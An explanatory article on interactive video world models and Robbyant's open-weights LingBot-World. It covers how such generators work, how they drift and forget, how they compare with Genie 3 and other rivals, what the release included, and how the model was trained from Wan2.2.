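# Robbyant's LingBot-World, an open-source generator of interactive worlds

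## Interactive world models before January 2026

An interactive world model is an AI system that generates video of an environment piece by piece while someone moves through it. The user supplies a picture or a written description, then presses keys or moves a mouse, and each new stretch of video has to fit both those controls and the scene so far. LingBot-World, which the Chinese robotics company Robbyant released in January 2026, is one such system. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the broader idea of a world model to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that the mind carries a working model of the outside world. Engineers now use the term "world model" for systems that predict the next state of an environment from its past and an action, and they train robots and driving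 software on such predictions.

An ordinary video generator takes one instruction and returns a finished clip, so the user cannot decide to turn left halfway through. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, an interactive model draws each new observation oₜ₊₁ from a probability distribution p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ), where Hₜ is the history of everything shown and done so far, aₜ is the action the user has just taken, and cₜ is any extra condition, such as a line of text calling for rain. The user looks at the result and acts again. Liu and colleagues require such a system to give the user fine control, keep the world consistent over a long session, and respond immediately. The last two requirements conflict because a longer history takes more computing time to process.

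A game engine also responds to key presses, and far more dependably, because it keeps an explicit description of its world. In *Matrix-game 2.0*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) used the commercial engine Unreal to produce training footage, and they list what it provides: a mesh that marks where a character can walk, rules that keep the character out of walls, the exact camera pose (the virtual camera's position and direction at each frame), and rendering that gives the same picture from the same inputs. The engine keeps the geometry of a wall behind the player in memory even when the wall is out of view. An interactive video model usually stores no such geometry, so when the player turns round, it must generate the wall again from earlier frames and the regularities it learned from training video.

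In *Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its own interactive model, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) count frame-by-frame generation as a strength. They call the resulting worlds "far more dynamic and rich" than those made with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which need an explicit 3D representation of a scene. Nobody has to build a level by hand, but a room may not look the same when the player returns to it.

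### From a key press to pixels

Matrix-Game 2.0, which the company Skywork AI published in August 2025, is a good example because He and colleagues describe every stage. An encoder compresses video by a factor of eight in both height and width, and packs four successive frames into one latent frame, the compressed form in which the model generates video. A picture of 352 by 640 pixels becomes a grid of 44 by 80 cells, each holding a short list of numbers. When a player looking down a street presses W to walk forward, the software attaches the W to particular frames and feeds it into the network's layers, so that the key can influence what the network draws.

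The network is a diffusion model. In training, engineers blend random noise ε into a clean latent x₀ to get xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions, and the network typically learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over several denoising steps. Each step requires a full pass through the network. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, reduced the number of steps from 50 to four by distillation, which means training a fast student model to match a slower teacher. Matrix-Game 2.0 uses three steps.

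In each pass, the network splits the latent frames into small patches called tokens and relates them through attention. For each token, it computes how relevant every other token is and mixes in information accordingly, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) puts one latent frame of 480p video at about 1,560 tokens. At 16 frames per second, with four frames to a latent frame, a minute of video is 240 latent frames, or about 374,000 tokens.

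Most video generators use bidirectional attention, in which every frame can draw on every other frame, including later ones. This improves quality but rules out live play, because later frames of a game depend on keys the player has not yet pressed. It also causes long waits. Yin and colleagues' bidirectional model took 219 seconds to generate a 128-frame clip, and a viewer saw nothing until it had finished. With causal attention, the model instead generates a short run of frames, called a chunk, at once, and each frame can draw only on its own chunk and earlier ones. If each chunk has k latent frames, numbered from zero across the video, frame i may use frame j only when ⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋. Generating each new piece of video from the earlier pieces is called autoregressive generation. It treats the probability of the whole video as a product of smaller predictions, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ |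 x₁, x₂) and so on. Yin and colleagues' causal student model showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then ran at about 9.4 frames per second.

Matrix-Game 2.0 generates video in chunks of three latent frames, or about twelve video frames. At the model's 25 frames per second, each chunk lasts just under half a second. If a player releases the W key just after a chunk begins, the player keeps walking until that chunk ends.

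The model keeps a KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier chunks so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new chunk. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) describes how the cache is used and updated. The denoiser runs all its steps on the new chunk while drawing on the cache, then makes another pass over the result to extract that chunk's keys and values and adds them to the cache for the next round. Matrix-Game 2.0 has a fixed-size cache and drops the oldest entries as new ones arrive.

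A decoder then turns the latent frames back into pixels, a stage that can greatly affect speed. *WorldPlay* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the generator inside Tencent's HY-World 1.5, which initially ran at 2.8 frames per second. Spreading the diffusion network over several processors and lowering its numerical precision raised that only to 3.8. Doing the same for the encoder and decoder raised it to 16, and sending out each frame as soon as it was decoded raised it to 24.

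### Drift and forgetting

Each chunk becomes part of the input for the next. A model trained on real footage learns from flawless earlier frames, but during play those frames are its own output, and it builds on their small faults as if they were part of the scene. This mismatch is known as exposure bias (*Rolling Forcing*, 2025). It causes drift, the gradual loss of image quality or scene structure as errors build up. Colours and textures shift, and movement gradually stops.

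In *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), video quality stayed roughly level from chunk to chunk when the model received real footage as its history, but fell in later chunks when it received its own output. This indicates that the flawed history caused the decline, rather than the length of the video. One remedy is to train the model on histories it has generated itself, so that it learns to cope with its own mistakes. Matrix-Game 2.0 uses this method, known as Self-Forcing. It helps, but according to *Rolling Forcing*, severe errors return once a run goes on for longer than the stretches used in training.

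A model can maintain image quality and still fail to remember what a place looked like. A player might walk away from a red door, for example, and return to find a crisp, well-lit blue one. Zhang and Agrawala call the loss of quality drifting and the loss of memory forgetting, and they treat the two problems as a dilemma. Better memory keeps a scene consistent, but it also preserves errors and passes them on. Relying less on past frames interrupts the errors but makes the model forget.

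He and colleagues ran into this dilemma when they varied the size of their KV cache. Distortions appeared earlier with nine latent frames in the cache than with six. Their explanation is that the larger cache kept early faults available for longer, until the model treated them as part of the scene. The evidence is a side-by-side comparison of pictures from one model, so it illustrates the dilemma more than it measures it. A six-frame cache holds only about one second of video, so a door that left the picture ten seconds ago is no longer in it.

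Zhang and Agrawala also report that drift disappears if the model can access even a single future frame. They generate the end of a video first and then fill in the rest, so every chunk has a clean target to approach. This is a serious option for films, but an interactive world cannot use it because the end depends on where the player chooses to go.

Drift can even raise a model's test scores. The Matrix-Game 2.0 paper compares its model with the first version of Yume, a rival from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Matrix-Game 2.0 scored lower on the consistency of objects (0.71 against 0.77) and of scenes (0.76 against 0.80). The paper suggests that this was because Yume's video tended to freeze after it broke down. Matrix-Game's developers had an interest in that explanation, but a frozen picture does score well on consistency.

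### The field in late 2025

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, and Skywork AI published Matrix-Game 2.0 the same month. Yume-1.5 and HY-World 1.5 followed in December. Mao, Li and colleagues developed Yume-1.5 at Shanghai AI Laboratory (*Yume1.5*, 2025), and HY-World 1.5 uses WorldPlay as its generator. The figures below are the developers' own. H100, A100 and H800 are Nvidia processors for data centres.

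| Model | Picture | Frames per second | Hardware | Length of run | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 720p | 24 | not given in the announcement | a few minutes | limited research preview |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 352 × 640 | 25 | one H100 | about a minute | weights and code |
| Yume-1.5 | 540p | 12 | one A100 | 30 seconds in tests | code; weights promised |
| HY-World 1.5 | 720p | 24 | eight H800s | about 30 seconds | code; weights for 480p |

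Genie 3 led on duration and memory. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put its visual memory at up to one minute. In their example, a ruined temple, the trees beside a building look the same at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40, although they pass in and out of view. Users could also type instructions during a session to change the weather or add new characters. According to the announcement, Genie 3 allowed a narrow range of actions, handled several independent agents in one scene poorly, could not reproduce real places accurately, and mostly produced legible text only when the prompt supplied it. Google DeepMind gave access to a small group of academics and creators, so most researchers could not check these figures in 2025.

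The other three projects aimed for open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download. Matrix-Game 2.0 was small, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the fastest for its hardware. It did not accept text input. Its developers acknowledge that the model had no explicit memory and that, in scenes unlike the training data, colours could oversaturate when a player walked forward for a long time or tilted the camera up. Their claim of minute-long video should be treated with some caution because their scored comparisons used sequences of 597 frames, about 24 seconds.

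Sun and colleagues tested for that missing memory by sending the camera along a path and back again, over at least 250 frames, and comparing each frame of the return with the frame from the same spot on the way out. They measured the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 9.57 and WorldPlay 18.94. Gen3C, which keeps an explicit 3D record of the scene, scored 15.37 but could not run live. These are a competitor's measurements, but they agree with what Skywork had conceded. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), the report on the successor model, also says that version 2.0 lacked the means to stay consistent over a minute.

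Yume-1.5 offered the widest choice of inputs. Users could start from a picture or text, move with keys, and add events by describing them, such as a dragon breathing fire. Instead of a KV cache, it kept a compressed history, with recent frames in fair detail and older ones in less and less, so the time per chunk stopped growing after about eight chunks. In 30-second runs, its image-quality score over the last five seconds was 0.601, against 0.542 for a version not trained this way. That test measures drift but doesn't show whether the model remembers places it revisits. Mao and colleagues report cars that drove backwards, people who walked in reverse, and weaker results in dense crowds. They call the system real-time, but they trained it on video at 16 frames per second and it generated only 12, so video shown as it is generated would play at three-quarters speed.

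HY-World 1.5 did the most among the open systems to remember places the user revisits. For each new chunk of 16 frames, WorldPlay combines the most recent chunks with older ones whose camera pose suggests that they show the same place. It then relabels the older chunks as recent, because attention tends to fade with distance in time. Mao and colleagues had rejected this kind of retrieval, arguing that a keyboard-driven model cannot determine its camera pose accurately enough. Sun and colleagues address the objection by converting every input into both a key and a camera pose. They admit that the search can still pick the wrong frames when something large blocks the view.

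Publicly available models were less capable than the headline figures suggested. *HY WorldPlay*, Tencent's repository page, offered only a 480p model that starts from a picture. Its sample script generated 125 frames, or about five seconds of video at 24 frames per second.

### The obstacles Robbyant named

*Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), Robbyant's report on LingBot-World, describes existing video generators as "dreamers" rather than "simulators", arguing that they produce plausible changes in pixels without modeling cause and effect or the persistence of objects out of sight. The distinction is less sharp than these labels imply, since the interactive models of 2025 also learned from pixels, and the return-path scores suggest that some of them retained little about an object once it left the screen. The report also names three practical obstacles.

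Interactive world models need video labelled with the user's actions, but almost none of the video on the web records which keys or movements produced each frame. Skywork therefore made its own. Automated characters wandered through Unreal scenes while software logged every input, and a plugin did the same inside an existing game. The two pipelines produced more than 1.2 million clips. Mao and colleagues instead inferred key presses from the camera's path in films of people walking. This provides footage of real streets, but the method can label only movement. For events, they generated 10,000 clips with another video model, of which 4,000 passed a manual check.

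The second obstacle is staying coherent over minutes. Robbyant attributes the difficulty to "catastrophic forgetting" in standard diffusion models, which are suited to clips of a few seconds. Of the four systems in the table, only Genie 3 was claimed to have visual memory as long as a minute, and its developers described that consistency as an emergent capability. Open developers therefore had a result to aim for but no published method for achieving it.

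The third is the amount of computation diffusion sampling needs, because it runs a large network repeatedly. Distillation cuts the number of passes, but each pass still has to fit into a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the network. Mao and colleagues attribute the backward-driving cars to this limit. They think five billion parameters are too few, and that a larger model would respond too slowly to play.

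## What Robbyant released in January 2026

Robbyant is the robotics company of Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology firm behind the payment service Alipay. Ant set it up in Shanghai at the end of 2024 under the Chinese name Ant Lingbo Technology, with registered capital of 100 million yuan (about $13.7 million), according to Reuters' *Ant Group enters China's growing humanoid robot industry amid rising tech interest*. The company formally launched in March 2025, according to The Star's *Ant Group unit enters China's humanoid robotics sector with first product* (2025). A Chinese technology site's test of the later version of LingBot-World, 爱范儿's *LingBot-World 2.0 实测* (2026), instead gives the founding date as February 2025.

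Robbyant's first product was the R1, a 110-kilogram wheeled humanoid robot with two arms, which it showed in September 2025. At a Shanghai trade show, one R1 put ingredients into a wok in a mock kitchen. Robbyant's chief executive, Zhu Xing, told The Star that the company was a newcomer and would concentrate on "developing intelligence". Its website now describes the aim as "one brain for all robots" (Robbyant's *Intelligence in Action, Benefits for Everyone*).

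### Why a robotics company built a world generator

Robots learn skills largely from recordings of robots at work, which are slow and expensive to make. On 30 January 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Robbyant had trained its robot-control model LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of real-world data, and that Ant thought software to control every kind of robot would need more. Digital Today's summary of the story adds that the industry sees world models as a way round the shortage, because robot software can be trained in generated scenes. Robbyant announced LingBot-World as a "digital sandbox" for robots, self-driving cars and games. It argued that varying the lighting and the position of objects would prepare the software for real rooms.

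In January, using LingBot-World to train robots was still mostly a plan. The technical report, *Advancing Open-source World Models*, demonstrates three other uses. In the first, typed commands alter a scene, for instance by setting off fireworks above a castle. In the second, a small vision-language model is given a picture and generates ten seconds of key presses to explore it. In the third, separate software turns the generated video into a 3D point cloud. The user can walk and look around but do little else, and the report acknowledges that picking up a particular cup from a cluttered table is difficult, which is close to what a kitchen robot has to do. Training a machine to find its way through a building would be less demanding.

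Robbyant released LingBot-World during what it called "Evolution of Embodied AI Week". Embodied AI is software that perceives and acts through a physical body. LingBot-Depth, which measures how far away things are, came out on 27 January, according to Robbyant. LingBot-VLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, came next. By then it ran on robots from at least two manufacturers, Galaxea Dynamics and AgileX Robotics (Robbyant). LingBot-World followed on 29 January, and a day later the company announced LingBot-VA, a second robot-control model (GMT8 Press, *Ant spirit wave open source embodiment world model LingBot-VA*, 2026).

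LingBot-VA is the nearest relative of LingBot-World, and the two papers share four authors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, start from a complaint about models such as LingBot-VLA, which go straight from what the camera sees, oₜ, to a movement, aₜ. One network then has to learn to recognise objects, predict physics and control motors, all from the same limited recordings. LingBot-VA divides the work into two steps:

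- predict the coming video from the video so far, oₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | o≤ₜ);
- infer the movement that would lead from the present picture to the predicted one, aₜ ~ g(· | oₜ, oₜ₊₁).

LingBot-VA can learn the first step from ordinary film, so it needs robot recordings only for the second. LingBot-World works in the opposite direction, taking a movement and returning a picture. LingBot-VA also has an advantage against drift, because the robot's camera keeps supplying real images to correct the predicted ones. To save time, it plans the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones, and it can work out a movement from a predicted frame that is still partly noise. On 50 simulated tasks, it succeeded 92.9% of the time in the easy setting and 91.6% in the hard one. Motus, the best rival listed in the model card, Robbyant's *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), scored 88.7% and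 87.0%.

These results support the idea that predicting video helps a robot, but they provide little evidence about whether a playable world does. Li and colleagues write that interactive environments learned mainly for games "may not directly transfer to precise robotic manipulation".

### What could be downloaded, and when

The announcement of 29 January covered the technical report, code for running the model, and three variants. Base (Cam) and Base (Act) are versions of LingBot-World-Base, the slower, higher-quality model. Base (Cam) follows camera poses, and Base (Act) follows key actions. LingBot-World-Fast is the real-time model. An early copy of the model card from Robbyant (2026) offers only Base (Cam) and marks the other two as still to come, although the log on the project's GitHub page, Robbyant's *LingBot-World* (2026), has the entry "technical report, code, and models" for that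 day. Later entries in the log give the release dates of the other two variants.

| Variant | Control | Weights available | Later scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Cam) | camera poses | 29 January | |
| Base (Act) | key actions | 2 March | 10 April, simpler key input |
| Fast | camera poses | 2 April | 7 April, first scripts for running it |

Nine weeks after the announcement, Robbyant released the model that made LingBot-World playable. Until then, outsiders could assess its speed only from Robbyant's figures and recordings.

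With Base (Cam), the user can set the camera's path in advance but, as with an ordinary video generator, cannot change it during generation. The user supplies a picture, a written description and two camera files. One file holds the camera's position and direction for every frame, and the other holds the properties of the lens. A program called ViPE can extract both from an existing video. Users can also leave out the camera files, and the model then determines the movement. Robbyant's sample command generates 161 frames, about ten seconds at 16 frames per second, on eight processors.

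Base (Act) came closer to ordinary controls. From April, a user could write a line such as "w-10,a-10" to specify which keys to hold and for how long, but had to do so before generation began. Fast generates video chunk by chunk, but its sample command reads a prepared camera path from a folder and produces 81 frames, or about five seconds. Anyone who wanted to steer Fast from a keyboard had to build that connection themselves.

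They also needed powerful hardware. NVIDIA's *LingBot-World*, a page of instructions for running the model in the chipmaker's FlashDreams software, lists a minimum of about 120 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a standard H100 has. For people with less, Robbyant recommends a version of Base (Cam) that an outside developer made by storing each parameter in four bits. This version needs much less memory, but its output may be somewhat less sharp and steady.

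### What "open-source" covered

Robbyant published the weights and the code for running them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the software, provided they keep the licence text and the notices of authorship. A game studio could build a product on LingBot-World without asking or paying Robbyant. The large model of version 2.0, released in July, came with a non-commercial licence.

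Robbyant did not release the training data. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the LingBot-World collection holds three models and no dataset, while the LingBot-VA and LingBot-VLA collections each include a dataset (Robbyant). The company gives no reason for the difference, but the footage for LingBot-World included recordings of games and licensed 3D scenes, which may be harder to share. On the project's website, *LingBot-World*, Robbyant calls the system that gathered and labelled this material "proprietary".

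The release also did not include the training code. *Advancing Open-source World Models* promises "model weights and inference codebase", where inference means running a finished model, and the repository's instructions cover only inference. They also leave out the software behind the real-time demonstrations, which had to receive a player's key presses and return images continuously.

"Open weights with open inference code" describes this release more accurately than "fully open-source", the technical report's phrase. The difference matters most to researchers, who can run the model, measure it and train it further on their own footage, none of which Genie 3 allows. They cannot repeat Robbyant's training or check whether a test image resembles something in the training data. The report explains the training stages and the mathematics behind them, so another laboratory could attempt something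 similar, but it would have to collect its own video and write much of the software.

### The comparison with Genie 3

Early in the technical report, a table sets LingBot-World beside the three open systems of 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and Mirage 2, a closed world generator from the start-up Dynamics Lab. Its contents are these:

| System | Domain | Length | Motion | Picture | Real-time | Open-source |
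|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | game | short | low | 480p | yes | yes |
| Yume-1.5 | general | short | low | 480p | no | yes |
| HY-World 1.5 | general | medium | low | 720p | yes | yes |
| Mirage 2 | general | long | medium | 480p | yes | no |
| Genie 3 | general | long | medium | 720p | yes | no |
| LingBot-World | general | long | high | 720p | yes | yes |

LingBot-World has the best entry in every column and is the only model with the top grade for motion. Yet *Advancing Open-source World Models* never defines the grades for length and motion. It gives no cutoff in seconds between "short" and "medium", and the grades do not match the figures from the models' own developers. The table lists Matrix-Game 2.0 as short and HY-World 1.5 as medium, although Skywork had claimed a longer run for Matrix-Game 2.0 than HY-World 1.5's developers had for theirs. This may be because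 Skywork's scored tests were brief, but Robbyant gives no reason.

The grades for motion are harder to defend. Robbyant measured motion with VBench, a set of automatic tests for generated video, but only for Yume-1.5, HY-World 1.5 and its own model. The two rivals both scored above 0.7 out of 1, yet the table rates their motion "low". Genie 3 and Mirage 2 have no score, so their "medium" grades are Robbyant's impression.

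A smaller problem is that the last three columns list LingBot-World as having 720p pictures and real-time play, but the report's speed of 16 frames per second is for 480p video, whereas Google DeepMind gave Genie 3's speed at 720p.

Robbyant could hardly have tested Genie 3 properly before publishing, because Google DeepMind had opened it only to a small group. Instead, Robbyant downloaded two Genie 3 videos, one of flying and one of a ship, used ViPE to recover the camera's path in each, and generated video along the same path with Base (Cam). Viewers can judge the results by eye, but nobody scored them. The comparison is also uneven, because Genie 3 generates its video live while Base (Cam) has no time limit.

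Google widened access to Genie 3 on the same day. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced a web application in which people could describe or sketch a world, walk through it, alter other users' worlds and download videos of their visits. It was open only to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Project Genie virtual world generator* (2026). Each world lasted 60 seconds, less than Google had announced in August, and typed events were not yet available. Google opened the service to Ultra subscribers worldwide on 19 May (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*).

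On 29 January, a laboratory with eight data-centre processors could download and examine LingBot-World but not play it. An American subscriber could play in a Genie 3 world for a minute without special hardware, but had no way to inspect the model.

### Reception

Press coverage was brief and mostly repeated the company's account. KrASIA's *Robbyant releases LingBot-World model* reported three claims from Robbyant: interaction within milliseconds, nearly ten minutes of stable video, and "benchmark performance comparable to Google's Genie 3". The claim about milliseconds came from the headline of the press release, but the body gives the delay only as less than a second. On the stability of long videos, Robbyant says on its own website that scenes often lose their structure over long runs. The technical report does not support the comparison with Genie 3, since it includes no benchmark on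 which both models were tested.

The *South China Morning Post*'s coverage focused more on robots. According to Digital Today's summary, the newspaper reported that LingBot-World followed LingBot-VLA, and that Ant said its world model performs at a similar level to Genie 3. It grouped Ant with Tencent and SenseTime, two Chinese technology companies already working on world models for robots. Industry observers quoted in the summary thought that open releases could speed up the use of robots in industry, but that reliable operation on real machines remained a problem.

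Developers focused on the comparison with Google. Javi Lopez introduced the model on X as "Google Genie 3 but OPEN SOURCE", in a post that Gold preserves in *Real-Time Open Source World Generator*. Lopez promises real-time play at 16 frames per second and calls the project "100% open source". The teaching site DAIR.AI went further in its course notes, *LingBot-World*, and told students that the model outperforms Genie 3 and Mirage 2 in motion, treating an undefined grade in Robbyant's table as a test result.

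The release attracted users. About three weeks after the weights of Fast appeared, the model had some 7,500 downloads on Hugging Face (Robbyant). Only 11 people had marked it as a favourite, compared with 331 for Base (Cam), which had been available since the launch. NVIDIA's support for the model in FlashDreams is better evidence of professional interest. FlashDreams can stream the video as the model generates it, which was part of what Robbyant had left out.

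## How a video generator was trained to follow controls

Robbyant built LingBot-World by further training Wan2.2, an Alibaba video generator that turns a picture and a written description into a five-second clip. It first trained the model on clips of up to a minute, so that a place would stay the same for longer. It then added layers that let camera movements and key presses steer the video. The result was LingBot-World-Base, from which the company later derived its real-time model.

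*Advancing Open-source World Models* expresses the aim of the training as a formula:

max E[log p(xₜ … xₜ₊L | x<ₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊L)]

x stands for frames, a for the controls that go with them, and L for how far ahead the model predicts. Training adjusts the network to make real footage as probable as possible, given the earlier frames and the controls. For LingBot-World-Base, which generates a whole clip at once, t is zero.

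### Three sources of footage

To get round the shortage of video labelled with actions, Robbyant combined three sources.

| Source | Main contribution | Record of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | wide range of places and ways of moving | none; software estimates the camera pose |
| Game recordings | key presses matched to frames, and the effects of actions | logged keys and camera path |
| Unreal Engine renders | planned paths that return to earlier views | exact camera pose |

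The real video came from Robbyant's own collections and from public ones. Robbyant looked for first-person and third-person footage of exploration, such as walking, cycling or riding through a place. Software discarded clips that were too short or too low in resolution and split the rest at scene changes. Otherwise, a film edit from a street to a kitchen would teach the model that walking forward can cause such a jump. A vision-language model then rated each clip's brightness, sharpness and amount of motion, and recorded whether the view was first-person or third-person.

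For the game recordings, Robbyant built a capture platform that hid on-screen menus and displays, gave every key press a precise time stamp and saved the camera's path. The timing matters because a frame lasts only about 60 milliseconds at 16 frames per second. If the key log ran a quarter of a second late, four frames of turning would be labelled "no key pressed", and the model would learn to turn before the player pressed a key.

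Robbyant planned what the recordings should contain. In some sessions players wandered freely, while in others they followed loops or moved from one kind of place to another, such as from inside a building to the street. Players circled landmarks and examined details. They also walked backwards, turned full circle on the spot, and stood still while crowds or traffic went by. Such behaviour is rare in most footage, but users of an interactive world will often stop and look around. Other recordings showed actions with consequences, including opening doors, picking things up and fighting.

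In Unreal, an automated program chose a starting point in a 3D scene, generated a camera path, checked it for collisions and rendered the video. Some paths were geometric, such as rectangles of different sizes or several full turns at varying speeds. Others linked random points and made the camera look back towards where it had been. Robbyant also imported paths from physical devices, which preserved the shakiness of human hands and people's habit of scanning a room twice.

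The loops and backward looks are meant to teach the model to remember places it returns to. Real footage mostly moves forward, and if the camera never returns to a place, the model isn't trained to remember it. On a loop, the correct picture at the end depends on the picture at the start, so if the model turns a red door blue, its output differs from the footage and the training error rises. This reasoning is sound, but Robbyant reports no comparison with a model trained without loops, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

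### Recovering the camera's path from ordinary video

Real video has no log of the camera's position, so Robbyant estimated it with a program called MegaSaM. Such programs rely on parallax, the way a nearby lamp post shifts further across the picture than a distant hill when the camera moves sideways. Software can use many such shifts to work out a camera path and a set of distances that together fit the footage.

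*MegaSaM* (2024) lists reasons older methods often fail on casual video. A hand-held camera may hardly move or only rotate, which produces little parallax. Focal length can vary widely between videos, and people and vehicles move through the scene. A bus driving left across the whole picture looks much like a camera moving right. MegaSaM therefore adds a depth estimate from individual frames and a map of how likely each part of the picture is to be moving on its own, so it can give the bus less weight.

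The output is still an estimate, and where it is wrong, the model learns to connect a real picture with a movement that did not produce it. The games and Unreal scenes avoid this error, but they look less like the real world. Absolute scale is also hard to determine from a single moving camera, because a small room seen from nearby can look like a large one seen from further away. Robbyant does not explain how it put distances from the three sources on a common scale.

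Mao and colleagues had reduced camera paths to key presses such as "forward" or "left". Robbyant instead kept the camera poses, which preserve the speed and angle of each movement.

### Captions with the motion left out

A vision-language model wrote three kinds of caption for each clip. *Advancing Open-source World Models* illustrates them with a first-person walk round an East Asian temple courtyard:

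- The narrative caption tells the whole story, including how the camera glides past a statue, heads for some red doors and returns to the painted screens where it began.
- The scene-static caption lists the stone walls, screens, doors and soft light, and omits all movement of the camera or characters.
- The dense temporal caption divides the clip into intervals of five seconds and describes each one. Between seconds 30 and 35, the camera returns to the screens.

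The scene-static caption matters most for control because it leaves out camera movement, so the model can learn movement only from the controls. If every caption described the movement, a clip that turned left would come with both a sentence about turning left and a matching camera path, and the model could learn to follow the sentence and ignore the path. This would fail in live play, where the description usually stays the same while the player presses one key after another.

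The example prompts Robbyant supplies with its code reflect both styles. One for Base (Cam) describes a castle that "approaches steadily", which suits a camera path fixed in advance. The prompt for LingBot-World-Fast describes a tree in a lake, mountains, clouds and gentle ripples, without mentioning the camera.

Narrative captions can guide the camera when a user supplies no path, and timed captions link a phrase to the moment an event happens. Robbyant does not say in what proportions it used the three caption types or which ones it used at each stage of training.

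### The model Robbyant started from

Alibaba's Wan team released Wan2.2 on 28 July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Wan-AI's model card for the text-to-video version, *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*. Robbyant used the image-to-video version. It could already depict how water moves and how a street looks from a different angle, so Robbyant did not have to use its own footage to train those abilities from scratch.

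Wan models use a form of diffusion called flow matching. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025), which builds on the earlier Wan2.1, describes the method. The blend of clean latent z₀ and noise ε takes a simple form,

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

so t = 0 is the clean video and t = 1 is pure noise. The network learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the video. Generation follows this direction in steps from t = 1 to t = 0.

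Near t = 1, noise hides almost everything, so the network can determine only large features, such as the height of the horizon or the position of a building. Near t = 0, the layout is fixed, and the network fills in fine details such as the texture of bricks. Wan2.2 therefore has two networks, called experts, with a high-noise expert for the early steps and a low-noise expert for the later ones. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* confirms that both the text-to-video and image-to-video models use this design.

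Each expert has about 14 billion parameters. Robbyant gives the total for LingBot-World as 28 billion, while Alibaba gives 27 billion for Wan2.2. Only one expert runs at each denoising step, so a step takes about as much computation as in a single 14-billion-parameter model. Many language models also use a mixture of experts, but they usually select experts separately for each token. Wan2.2 selects an expert based on the noise level and uses it for the whole clip at that step.

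vLLM's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B Diffusers*, a guide to running the text-to-video version, sets the switch at 0.875 by default. The blend is then still seven parts noise to one part video, so the high-noise expert handles only the roughest stage. *Mixture of Video Experts*, an explanatory article, instead places the switch where the proportion of noise has fallen by half, which does not match that default.

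Wan-AI tested the design by comparing four arrangements: the older Wan2.1 model alone, Wan2.1 with a new expert for the noisy steps, Wan2.1 with a new expert for the cleaner steps, and both new experts together. The two new experts together had the lowest error on validation data. This supports the design, although some of the gain may come from extra training data, since Alibaba trained Wan2.2 on 83.2% more videos than Wan2.1. Alibaba has not disclosed what those videos were, as *Mixture of Video Experts* notes. LingBot-World is therefore built on a model trained on a large amount of footage that neither company has described.

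### From five seconds to a minute

Robbyant began its further training with five-second clips, a length Wan2.2 could already handle. This first round widened the range of scenes and movements the model could produce. Robbyant then lengthened the clips in stages to 60 seconds. Longer clips were necessary because a five-second extract from the temple walk, for example, would contain either the first view of the painted screens or the return to them, but not both. In a one-minute clip, bidirectional attention can connect the two views.

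During this training, the model sometimes started from a single picture and sometimes continued a stretch of video, which, unlike a picture, shows how things are already moving. LingBot-World has no separate store for remembered places, so any memory it has must come from relations between frames in the same clip.

Long clips take a lot of computation. Wan's encoder compresses each group of four frames after the first into one latent frame and encodes the first frame separately, so a five-second clip of 81 frames becomes 21 latent frames, and a one-minute clip of 961 frames becomes 241. The one-minute clip has more than eleven times as many tokens, and attention takes about 130 times as much computation.

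No single processor could hold all this, so Robbyant divided the work in two ways. A method called FSDP2 splits the model's parameters between processors, along with the gradients and other values that training stores for each parameter. A second method, Ulysses, splits the clip along its length. At each attention layer, the processors exchange data so that each can compute part of the attention over the whole clip.

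Robbyant also changed how much noise the model saw. As the clips grew longer, it raised a setting called the flow shift, which moves training towards noisier steps. The standard formula is

t′ = st / (1 + (s − 1)t),

where s is the size of the shift. With s = 1 nothing changes. With s = 5, a step at t = 0.5 moves to 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Pure noise stays at 1 and clean video at 0, while everything between them becomes noisier.

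The formula comes from image generation. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) explains it with a picture in which every pixel has the same colour. Noise disturbs each pixel separately, so averaging the pixels gives an estimate of the colour that becomes more reliable as the picture gets larger. The uncertainty of the estimate for n pixels is t / ((1 − t)√n). To keep the same uncertainty with m pixels, t/(1 − t) has to grow by a factor of √(m/n), and solving for the new t gives the formula with s = √(m/n).

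Something similar happens in a long video. A minute spent in one courtyard contains hundreds of noisy views of the same walls, and the network can combine them to infer the layout even when each frame is too noisy to show it. The network then gets little practice at inventing a layout from nothing, which it must do at the start of every new clip. Training with more noise restores that practice. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to longer predictions in a model that forecasts driving scenes. Robbyant's own explanation is that noisy steps determine the structure of the whole scene, so extra training on them reduces drift.

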